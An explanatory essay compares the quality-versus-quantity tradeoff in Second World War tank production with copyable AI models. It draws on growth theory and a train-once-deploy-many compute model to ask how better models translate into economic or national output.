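# Copyable AI models and the tradeoff between quality and quantity

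## The wartime choice between better tanks and more tanks

Militaries have long had to choose between better weapons and more weapons. A better weapon usually takes more steel, labour and factory time, so a state with a fixed budget gets fewer of them. AI models differ because a developer pays once to create a model and can then copy it for almost nothing, without losing quality. Each running copy still needs chips, memory and electricity. How much useful work a better model yields, and how much national or military strength that work adds, depends on which of these resources runs short first.

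Tanks of the Second World War are the usual illustration of the older problem. Germany's Tiger I was a heavy tank of about 55 tonnes, and the 75 mm gun of the American M4 Sherman could not penetrate its frontal armour at any range. Germany built about 1,350 Tigers between August 1942 and August 1944. The United States built more than 49,000 Shermans, medium tanks of 30 to 38 tonnes, by July 1945, or about 36 for each Tiger. There is some truth, though less than this ratio suggests, in the popular moral that Germany chose quality, the Allies chose quantity, and quantity won.

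### What a fixed budget buys

Let B be the budget, q the quality of a tank and c(q) the cost of building one tank of that quality. The number of tanks the budget buys is

N = B / c(q)

and since c rises with q, a better tank means a smaller N. Whether the better tank is still the right one depends on what a single tank is worth in battle. Call that v(q). If the worth of a force were just the sum of the worth of its tanks, it would come to B × v(q) / c(q), and the rule would be simple: buy the better tank if it multiplies fighting value by more than it multiplies cost. A tank at twice the price has to do the work of two. (Real battles do not add up so neatly, but the rule will do as a first pass.)

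Prices in a single currency are the safest way to fill this in. The prices below come from Panzerworld's *product prices*, an enthusiast's compilation, though it draws on Fritz Hahn's reference books on German army weapons. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Tank | Price in Reichsmarks, without weapons | Whole tanks for 100 million Reichsmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Panzer IV (medium) | 103,462 | 966 |
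| Panther (medium) | 117,100 | 853 |
| Tiger I (heavy) | 250,800 | 398 |

A Tiger cost as much as 2.4 Panzer IVs or 2.1 Panthers. The Panther cost only 13 per cent more than the Panzer IV, but at ranges under 2,500 metres its gun penetrated more armour than the Tiger's. So c(q) rises with quality, but not always in proportion, because a good design can add a lot of quality for a small increase in cost.

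Sources disagree about the Tiger's price. Another common figure for the procurement price is 290,375 Reichsmarks, and Panzerworld gives 399,800 for a combat-ready vehicle. Henschel, the manufacturer, estimated 645,000 for a sale to Japan in December 1942, and the crew manual of August 1943 lists 800,000, along with 300,000 hours of labour. The historian Steven Zaloga thinks the Japanese price is closer to the underlying cost. Bruce Newsome argues instead that the export price included a 55 per cent profit margin and that the manual's figures were propaganda, meant to make crews more careful with the tank.

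The labour figures are less reliable. American Heritage (2025) repeats as fact the claim that a Tiger took 300,000 hours to build. The usual figures are 48,000 hours for a Sherman and 2,000 for a Panther. A Tiger cannot plausibly have taken 150 times the labour of a Panther when it cost about twice as much. The counts must cover different things, perhaps only final assembly for one tank and the whole supply chain for another, so comparisons between them are unreliable. A more modest estimate is that a Tiger took about twice as long to build as other German tanks of the period, which is consistent with the prices.

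Comparisons across currencies are even less precise. At Panzerworld's rate of 40 to 50 US cents per Reichsmark, a Tiger cost as much as 1.6 to 3 Shermans, depending on the variant. Searle, in *Panzerkampfwagen VI 'Tiger II'*, says that the Tiger's heavier successor cost eight times as much as a Sherman. He doesn't explain how he got that figure, and the listed prices give a multiple of between 2 and 3.6.

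If a Tiger cost at most three Shermans, price explains at most a factor of three in the 36-to-one ratio of Shermans to Tigers. The rest has to come from the budget, B. At these prices, the United States spent at least twelve times as much on Shermans as Germany spent on Tigers, partly because the United States had a larger economy and partly because Germany spent most of its tank budget on other vehicles.

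### The Tiger's small share of German output

This second reason is the strongest objection to the popular moral. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, counts 45,600 German tanks and self-propelled guns for 1940 to 1945, against 109,700 Soviet ones. The Tiger I was about 3 per cent of the German total. If Germany had spent the Tiger money on Panzer IVs at the listed prices, it would have had about 3,300 of them instead of 1,350 Tigers, a gain of some 1,900 vehicles, or 4 per cent of its total. Even if each Tiger cost the crew manual's 800,000 Reichsmarks, the highest figure quoted, the gain would have been about 9,100, compared with a gap of 64,000 with the Soviet Union alone.

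Harrison instead attributes the Soviet lead in tank output to mass production. In 1942, when the outcome on the eastern front was still uncertain, Soviet industry built four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany did, even though its output per worker before the war was at most 40 per cent of Germany's on the more pessimistic estimates he cites. In January 1944 German factories were trying to make 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle where Soviet factories made 6, and 42 types of aircraft where Soviet factories made 18. German officers kept asking for specialised weapons and frequent improvements, and each change cut into the long production runs that keep costs down. Harrison reaches this explanation by ruling out prewar capacity, resources and planning. He admits that the documentation is very imperfect, but the difference in the number of types is hard to explain away.

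In his account, the armies were trading off quality, quantity and variety. He says the Soviet army took quality to mean robustness in the hands of conscripts, which went well with low cost, so it did not simply settle for worse tanks.

Long production runs also lower c(q), which the formula treats as a given. According to The National Interest's *Sherman, T-34 and Cromwell*, the price of the T-34, the main Soviet medium tank, fell from 269,000 to 135,000 rubles as volume grew. A country has to commit to one good-enough design to get most of this saving, because repeated redesigns keep the cost per tank high. Henschel's engineers, for example, revised the Tiger at least six times in 1942 alone.

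### Crews, fuel, ships and breakdowns

Crews and fuel were limits as well as money. A Tiger and a Panzer IV each took a crew of five, so the 3,300 extra Panzer IVs in the exercise above would have needed about 16,000 men, while the Tigers needed under 7,000. They would also have needed fuel. Searle notes that some Tiger II crews in the last months of the war had too little training. A country that runs out of crews before it runs out of steel should put its crews in better tanks, even if those tanks are poor value for what they cost.

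Factory space also limited tank production. Newsome argues that Tigers were rare because part of a single factory built them, not because they were especially hard to build. Henschel delivered 489 production Tiger IIs of the more than 1,500 the army had planned, and Searle attributes most of the shortfall to Allied bombing.

American Heritage points out that every Sherman had to cross an ocean on existing tank transports, which favoured a smaller and lighter vehicle, and that a tank is a poor use of resources if it breaks down thousands of miles from its factory. Reliability was therefore a large part of quality for the American army.

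German heavy tanks have a reputation for breaking down, and some of it is deserved. The first five Tiger IIs to reach a combat division were in such bad condition that the Germans had to destroy them before they fought, and the first battalion with Tiger IIs on the eastern front arrived with 8 of its 45 in working order. According to an opinion essay from the Hoover Institution, more than 150 of the first 200 Panthers at Kursk, in July 1943, were out of action within 48 hours, mostly through breakdowns. (The essay's figures need some care, because the 24,000 T-34s it credits to Soviet factories in 1943 match Harrison's total for all Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns that year.) But Searle also reports that later Tiger II units were nearly as reliable as the Panzer IV and more reliable than the Panther. From May 1944 to March 1945, an average of 65 per cent of Tigers in the west and 70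 per cent in the east were operational, against 71 and 68 per cent of Panzer IVs. The breakdowns look more like a result of rushing a new design into service than a permanent consequence of higher quality.

The Tiger may have been worth its higher price in battle. By one count, the German heavy tank battalions destroyed 8,100 enemy tanks and lost 1,482 of their own, a ratio of about 5.5 to one. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because it rests partly on the battalions' own claims and because Tigers late in the war fought mainly on the defensive, where any tank does better. The Tiger cost 2.4 times as much as a Panzer IV. It was therefore worth the money if a Panzer IV in the same positions would have destroyed fewer than about 2.3 tanks for each loss, but there is no way to test that.

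The air war is a clearer case of quality mattering. In early 1944 the US Army Air Force brought in long-range escort fighters, the P-51 Mustangs, which substantially outperformed the outdated Messerschmitts they met. According to the chapter *Disintegration* in Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction*, the Luftwaffe lost a third of its fighters in February and more than half in March, and within five months its entire complement of fighter pilots was dead or disabled. German factories meanwhile raised aircraft output from 1,323 in February to 3,538 by September, most of them fighters, but the extra aircraft could not replace the pilots. The Mustangs came in their thousands, so this was hardly a win for quality over quantity, but it does show that more machines of an outclassed type can be worth very little.

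In Discover Magazine, Zaloga says that industrial war requires a careful balance of quality and quantity. This view is closer to the evidence than the popular moral about wartime tanks.

### The drawings were copyable too

Although tanks are physical and AI models are digital, they are partly comparable because a tank's design is information. Ten American manufacturers, including locomotive builders and the Ford Motor Company, made Shermans to a common basic design. A single plant at Grand Blanc, Michigan, built 11,385 of them, more than eight times the total production of the Tiger I. Three Soviet factories each built more than 8,800 Il-2 aircraft. A second set of drawings cost next to nothing, and a second factory could use them without taking anything away from the first (economists call such a good non-rival). When the Red Army captured a largely intact Tiger near Leningrad, it could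 study the whole design but gained only one tank.

Economists split such costs in two. A fixed cost is what a producer pays once, whatever the number of units, and the marginal cost is what each further unit costs. For a tank the fixed cost covers design, prototypes and tooling, and the marginal cost is mostly steel and labour. Writing F(q) for the fixed cost and m(q) for the marginal cost, the number that a budget buys becomes

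N = (B − F(q)) / m(q)

The Tiger's problem was m(q), the cost of building each tank at quality q. However good the design was, Germany had to pay for the thicker armour, larger engine and heavier transmission again for every tank it built.

AI models like those behind today's chatbots and coding assistants have the same two sorts of cost in different proportions. The first is training, the computation a developer performs once per model to produce its weights. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, so anyone who copies the file has copied the model. The second is inference, which means running the model to do work, and this cost recurs with every use. Developers measure the work in tokens, units of text about three quarters of a word long, and every token the model reads or writes takes some computation. Inference compute is the chips, memory and electricity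 available for running the model.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can share one stored set of weights, much as many factories could share one set of drawings. An agent is one continuously running session of a model that carries out a task with tools, for instance by searching files or writing and testing a program.

Training and the research leading up to it therefore count toward F(q), while inference counts toward m(q). A developer who spends ten times as much on training pays that amount only once, and if the new model needs no more computation per token than the old one, every chip that ran the old model can run the new one. In contrast, a better tank design could not turn the Panzer IVs already in the field into Tigers with no increase in weight or fuel use.

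In a hypothetical example, two countries each have enough inference compute to run 100,000 agents. One country's model completes 80 per cent of the tasks it attempts, and the other's completes 40 per cent. If both models need the same number of chips per agent and take equally long over a task, the first country completes twice as many tasks. The second would have to double its chips and run another 100,000 agents to catch up. But if the better model needs twice as many chips per agent, the first country can run only 50,000 agents, and the two countries complete the same number of tasks. Quality then comes at the expense of quantity, as it did in the choice between Tigers and Panzer IVs.

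The example also assumes that the hundred-thousandth agent is as useful as the first, that the second country cannot obtain the better model, and that a country is short of finished tasks rather than hardware. Each drone with a better model still needs its own airframe and motor, and the money spent on training does not cover their cost. Under those assumptions, the example raises a question that the tank budget did not, which is whether a lead in quality becomes a lead in numbers when a country pays for quality only once.

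## Copyable ideas and uncopyable inputs in growth theory

Economists studied this question before there were AI models to copy, because a producer also pays only once for a design, a recipe or a computer program. Growth theory, which studies why countries get richer, separates such ideas from the workers, machines and materials that put them to use. It describes fairly exactly how a better idea affects a country whose other resources stay the same. AI is harder to fit into this theory because a trained model is an idea that can also do the work.

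### Rival and excludable goods

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, classified goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a tank. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law and the cost of enforcement. The table applies these definitions to some of Romer's examples and to AI.

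| | Owner can keep others out | Owner cannot, or does not bother |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Tank, computer chip | Parking space at a shopping centre |
| Non-rival | Encrypted program, weights that a developer keeps secret | Basic research, open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) |

Romer argued that growth comes mainly from non-rival goods that are partly excludable. Firms pay to develop most new designs, and they would not do so if competitors could immediately use every result. But firms can't fully exclude others, who learn from the designs without paying for them. AI models are also only partly excludable, since rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own model on its outputs (distillation).

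### Why doubling everything more than doubles output

Let A be the stock of ideas, X the full list of rival inputs (workers, factories, materials) and F(A, X) the output they produce together. Suppose a firm builds an exact copy of its factory and hires the same number of workers again. The second factory can use the design the firm already has, so it produces as much as the first:

F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

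The firm has doubled its output without doubling its ideas. If it now doubles its ideas as well, and better ideas are worth anything at all, output must rise further:

F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Romer gave the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer wrote trillions, apparently by mistake, but the ratios are the same.) With the same design, two factories and 200 workers would make 4 million megabytes. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design and arrived at a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would get 6 million megabytes, tripling its output by doubling every input. The 50 per cent improvement from twice the engineering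 time is an assumption, but any improvement would take the total above 4 million.

Increasing returns also make it hard to pay for the design. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm's revenue covers its factories and workers but not its engineers. Similarly, an AI developer that sold tokens at the cost of chips and electricity would never recover the cost of training. So either the owner of an idea needs enough control over it to charge more than the running cost, or a government has to fund the idea through taxes, as with basic research.

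### The total stock of ideas

In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) tried to explain why income per person in the United States had risen from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 by the time he wrote. Machines alone cannot easily account for this. A new computer makes one worker more productive, so a country with twice as many workers needs twice as many computers to equip them equally well. But the code of the first spreadsheet program could help any number of workers at once.

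In the simplest version, each of L workers produces an amount A that depends on the ideas available. Total output is Y = A × L, and output per person is

Y / L = A

A country has to divide its machines among its people, but not its ideas. Income per person therefore depends on machines per head and on the total stock of ideas.

Until recently, the ideas came from human researchers. In the abstract of a 2022 survey, which appears in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones writes that the long-run growth rate is the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a constant number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. The supply of researchers ultimately depends on population. This limits growth, and no amount of investment in ordinary machines can raise that limit.

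### Weights are non-rival and running copies are rival

A trained model fits into Romer's scheme with its weights in A and its chips, memory and electricity in X. If the owner sends the file to a second data centre of the same size, the two do twice the work of one, provided the copies do not depend on each other. A better model with the same running cost then raises output in both. (How much training it takes to get a given improvement in A is a separate question.)

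Romer thought that human skills, unlike designs, were rival inputs, so he counted them in X along with the factories. His example was the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once or solve many problems at the same time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. The skill is also lost when the person dies.

A trained model doesn't fit this distinction, because its skill is stored in a file. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, emphasise that this includes tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and cannot write down as rules. An expert negotiator or diagnostician can teach this knowledge to only a few apprentices, but a model that has learned it from examples stores it in weights that a machine can copy, even though no person can read it there.

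But each use of the knowledge still takes a rival input. As Ide and Talamàs put it, knowledge is non-rival in principle, while applying it takes time, effort or computing power. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) describes "digital labor" itself as non-rival, because a developer can deploy a model to one user or a million at little extra cost. That is true of the model's weights but not of the work it does, since a million active users need far more chips than one. A customer service model can handle 1,000 queries as easily as one only if the chips for the other 999 are already idle.

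### Labour that capital can buy

A country with a good design for a tank, or for anything else, still needs people to build it, and it cannot quickly produce more people. A capable AI model does some of the work those people would otherwise do, which is the main reason economists do not treat AI as just another good idea.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, shows the change with two equations. In an industrial economy, output is

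Y = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, such as factories and machines, and L is human labour. A country can build more K, but L grows slowly. If labour earns 70 per cent of income and the equation takes its usual textbook form, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 23 per cent, because the extra machines have nobody to work them. With AI that can do any cognitive work and robots that can do any physical work, the equation becomes

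Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where M is AI compute and robots. Now a country can spend its savings on M as well as K, and doubling both nearly doubles output once M is much larger than L. The plus sign carries a very strong assumption, which is that a machine can replace a person in every job. Korinek makes this assumption openly, and most of the disagreement below is about what happens when it holds for some jobs and fails for others.

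Ide and Talamàs look at a single moment, with a fixed amount of compute, and ask how firms would reorganise. In their model, people differ in how hard a problem they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". AI turns compute into agents that all have the same knowledge, and the amount of compute limits how many there can be.

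The results depend on whether these agents can work alone. An autonomous agent can take on routine work or advise people, which mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who get cheap help in using their expertise. An agent that can only advise mostly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get answers without facing a new competitor. Total output is higher with autonomous agents, which makes sense given the assumption that compute is abundant compared with human time. If every agent has to wait for a person to bring it a problem, additional copies soon go unused.

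### The case for explosive growth

If a country can buy labour, it can reinvest its output in more labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this loop in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to argue that growth could become roughly ten times faster than in rich countries today. They call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year.

They start from two equations:

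Y = A × K^β

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

K now includes AI workers along with other capital, and β measures how much output rises when K does. In the second equation, which describes research, I is research spending, λ measures how much extra spending speeds up discovery, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Together, the equations imply that doubling a country's capital and research spending eventually raises its output by a factor of 2^(β + λ/φ). Growth accelerates if this factor is more than two, which happens when β + λ/φ is greater than 1.

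They use an estimate of λ/φ of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. If β is 1, as Romer's replication argument implies when capital can replace every other rival input, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5. The extra output can be invested in more inputs, which again raise output more than proportionally. Today this cycle cannot sustain itself, because people are among the inputs and investment cannot multiply them. If it could, any β above 0.68 would be enough, which leaves some room for inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land.

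Another of their arguments leaves out new ideas altogether. Even with technology frozen, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if AI workers were cheap enough to build. With s for the share of output that a country saves, they calculate that the cost per worker has to be below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

They then estimate the cost from a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, the cost was about $15,000 per worker, and a savings rate of 20 per cent would have been enough. But if the brain does ten times as many calculations, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost is $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of heavy demand on chip prices, and it assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency.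 Falling hardware prices, on the other hand, would lower the cost. The calculation is a weak forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the cost of running each copy.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they accept that regulation or scarce inputs could prevent it. Limits on energy and land would eventually stop such growth, though they estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

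### Weak links

The opposing view holds that most products require many different tasks, and that having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although millions of other parts worked. Economists call an input a weak link if it limits total output no matter how plentiful the other inputs are.

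Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model around this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The model's central parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose machine work becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human work, and firms respond by using about 3 per cent more of it relative to human work. Then σ is 0.3, and firms spend less on machine work because its price has fallen by more than its use has risen. If σ is above 1, they spend more on machine work as it gets cheaper, and it gradually takes up most of their spending.

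Take an economy with an output of 1, and let s now be the share of its spending that goes to tasks AI can take over. If AI makes these tasks x times more productive and nothing else changes, output becomes

[s × x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both outer exponents are −1, and the formula reduces to

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

Suppose AI can take over 80 per cent of tasks and makes them ten times more productive. Output is then 1 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6 times what it was. As AI becomes more productive, the first term shrinks towards zero, but output cannot exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5 times what it was, because AI cannot do the remaining 20 per cent of tasks.

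Jones and Tonetti apply the unlimited case to the present economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider infinitely productive AI that does half of all human work, a share worth a third of GDP. GDP would then rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and it would more than triple at 0.75. The result is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI.

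### What happens to the workers AI replaces

The worked example assumes that people whose tasks are automated do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu assume in a similar calculation that these people all move to the remaining tasks. If AI completely takes over 80 per cent of tasks, the other 20 per cent get five times as many workers and machines, which raises output by another factor of five. The table shows both versions for s = 0.8 and σ = 0.5.

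| Productivity gain on automated tasks (x) | Output if workers and machines stay put | Output if they move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 |

The movement of workers accounts for much of the apparent gap between the two camps. In one example with σ = 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu find that automating 90 per cent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. The static formula with σ = 0.3 gives a factor of only 2.7. The movement of workers multiplies output by 10, and the choice of σ explains the remaining factor of 3.7.

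Neither extreme is realistic. A redundant programmer cannot rewire a house next week but might be able to after a few years of training. Jones and Tonetti let labour shift to the remaining tasks in their full model of long-run growth, so the static formula is best read as a guide to the short run. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that assuming unlimited productivity exaggerates the gain. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold.

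### The evidence on substitution

Nobody can observe σ between all the tasks in an economy, so both sides rely instead on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. These are mostly below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature survey with a preferred estimate of 0.3 and two other studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

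They also read such estimates differently. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give them new tasks. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses. Jones and Tonetti want only the elasticity with the division of tasks held fixed, so they treat the estimates as an upper limit and choose a low value. This reasoning is sound and supports their side on σ, but it does not settle how many new tasks firms will hand over to AI.

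Computers offer a more direct test. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of national income should have risen as it became cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

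This is good evidence that computing power was a poor substitute for other inputs over the past fifty years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because choosing the matrix is the sort of task that AI developers are trying to automate. A low σ limits the gain from automating any fixed set of tasks. But if AI could do every task, s would be 1 and output would rise by the full factor x, whatever σ is.

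Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in American total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. The figure is shaky because it relies on an AI research tool's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool estimated, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. Still, it is hard to dispute that the spread of automation to new tasks mattered. If machines had become faster only at the tasks already automated in 1950, weak links among the other tasks would have limited growth long ago.

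### How fast the weak links disappear

Both camps agree that growth explodes if machines take over every task, and that leaving enough tasks to people can prevent this. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would probably not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were about one third, though they consider both figures pessimistic. They also point out that weak links concentrate the gains at the end of automation, because each task that AI takes over makes automating the rest more valuable.

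Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been on the old trend. Whether AI will eventually do every task or only most of them makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the second, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being usable at that point. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

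The main criticism is that even the faster case looks too much like the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever task was holding them back. He also suggests adding digital workers as an input that grows with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He has not built such a model, and he acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor also disputes the timing, though this is one blogger's judgement. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

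*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some formal support for Coey's point about bottlenecks. In its model, doing a task produces data that make AI better at that task. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, the economy puts more effort into the ones that lag behind, which produces the data needed to automate them. With a fixed amount of capital, the last human tasks disappear very slowly. If the economy can keep adding capital, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strong complements, while wages stagnate. That finite time could still be long, so the result does not refute the slow path that Jones and Tonetti expect over the next few decades.

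Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Production needs every link in the chain, so breaking one link can be enough to stop it. A lead in one narrow ability may therefore be more useful to an attacker than to an economy. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to total output and still cause great harm if someone used it to hack the financial system.

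How much a country gains from a better model depends on how much of its work the model can do. In the earlier example of two countries with 100,000 agents each, the country with the better model finished twice as many tasks. If σ is 0.5 and other inputs stay fixed, doubling the number of these tasks raises total output by only 11 per cent when they make up a fifth of the economy's spending, but by 67 per cent when they make up four fifths.

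More copies of the same model can raise only x, the amount of work done on tasks the model can already do. A better model can also raise s, the share of tasks the model can do, by taking over tasks that used to need people. When s = 0.8 and x = 10, output is 3.6 times its original level. An unlimited number of extra copies would raise output to 5 times its original level, while a model that could do 90 per cent of tasks would raise it to 5.3 times with x still at 10.

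## How one training run raises the output of every chip

Training improves an AI model, and a better model produces more with each chip that runs it. The research organisation Epoch AI has a short model, called "train once, deploy many", of how much extra output a given amount of extra training produces. The name refers to a large difference in scale, since a developer may train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

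### Deriving the formula

Let T be the computation spent on training a model, I the computation spent on running it, and f(T, I) the output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. One is Romer's replication argument with copies of a model in place of factories, so that doubling inference compute doubles output:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output from each unit of inference compute.

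The other assumption is that developers can exchange one kind of compute for the other, with a factor of ten in training replacing c factors of ten in inference. If c is 1, a model with ten times the training does the same work on a tenth of the inference compute. If c is 0.5, it needs about a third. In general, dividing training by x and multiplying inference by x^c leaves output unchanged:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

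This holds for any x, so set x equal to T. Training compute falls to one unit, and the first assumption turns the result into

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Ten times as much training multiplies the output of every chip that runs the model by 10^c, however many chips there are.

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Epoch AI's example starts with 10^26 calculations for each. The table gives compute in units of 10^26 calculations, with the initial output set to 1.

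| | Training | Inference | Total compute | Output if c = 0.5 | Output if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Twice of both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

A country that doubles its tank budget gets about twice as many tanks of the same quality. If c is 1, a country that doubles its compute gets twice as many copies of its AI model, and each copy also does twice as much, for four times the total output. A country with ten times a rival's compute would produce a hundred times as much. Two countries with equal compute that pooled it to train one model would together produce twice as much as they would separately.

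The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it over its life. Training should get c / (1 + c) of the compute, which is half if c is 1 and a third if c is 0.5.

Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI makes the chips. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute doubles too, and the stock's growth rate is multiplied by 2^c. Growth would accelerate even without better algorithms. Epoch AI calls this a toy model, since it assumes that chips never wear out and that all output goes into making more of them.

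### How developers exchange training for inference

The most common method is to train a smaller model for longer. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that the computation needed for each token is proportional to the model's size, at least for short texts. The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, is to use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of training computation. A developer that expects heavy use will train on far more. Google trained its Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, nearly 900 per parameter. Such a model takes more computation to train than a larger one of the same quality, but less for every token it reads or writes.

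A developer moves compute in the same direction when it uses its own large model to train a small one, which is called distillation. In pruning, the developer deletes the weights that matter least and retrains the rest.

Other methods save training by using more inference. With repeated sampling, a model attempts the same problem many times and a person or program picks the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

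1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A better-trained model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time on its first attempt achieves the same success rate with a tenth of the compute, if both models use the same compute per attempt.

A model can also reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more tokens per task. Similarly, a game-playing program can use tree search to look ahead through more possible moves before it chooses one.

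*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates the exchange rate for several of these methods. The last column below gives c, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Method | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training of a smaller language model | 16 times more | 5 times less | 0.6 |
| Pruning, largest image models tested | 5 times more | 10 times less | 1.4 |
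| Tree search in the board game Hex, weak play | 10 times less | 40 times more | 1.6 |
| Tree search in Hex, strong play | 40 times more | 13 times less | 0.7 |
| Repeated sampling for programming problems | 10 times less | 32 times more | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling with very cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more | 2 |

These values vary too much for c to be a constant. Apart from pruning, c is high where a model relies heavily on inference and low where it has already had a lot of training. This makes sense because the first extra training replaces the most wasteful attempts, leaving less for later training to save. A developer that already trains small models for a long time should probably expect a value nearer 0.6 than 1.5 from training them even longer.

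The bottom row is also a special case. Villalobos and Atkinson found such a wide exchange only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check answers and wrong ones do almost no harm. They do not expect many economically important tasks to be like this.

### Newer estimates of c

Epoch AI takes c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives figures that imply a value between 1 and 2. Both figures rely on Villalobos and Atkinson's work, so their agreement adds little evidence.

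A newer measurement, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), uses public test results to compare models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 per cent, the best models trained with about 10^25 calculations needed 111,300 tokens, while the best models trained with a tenth as many calculations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the exchange at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

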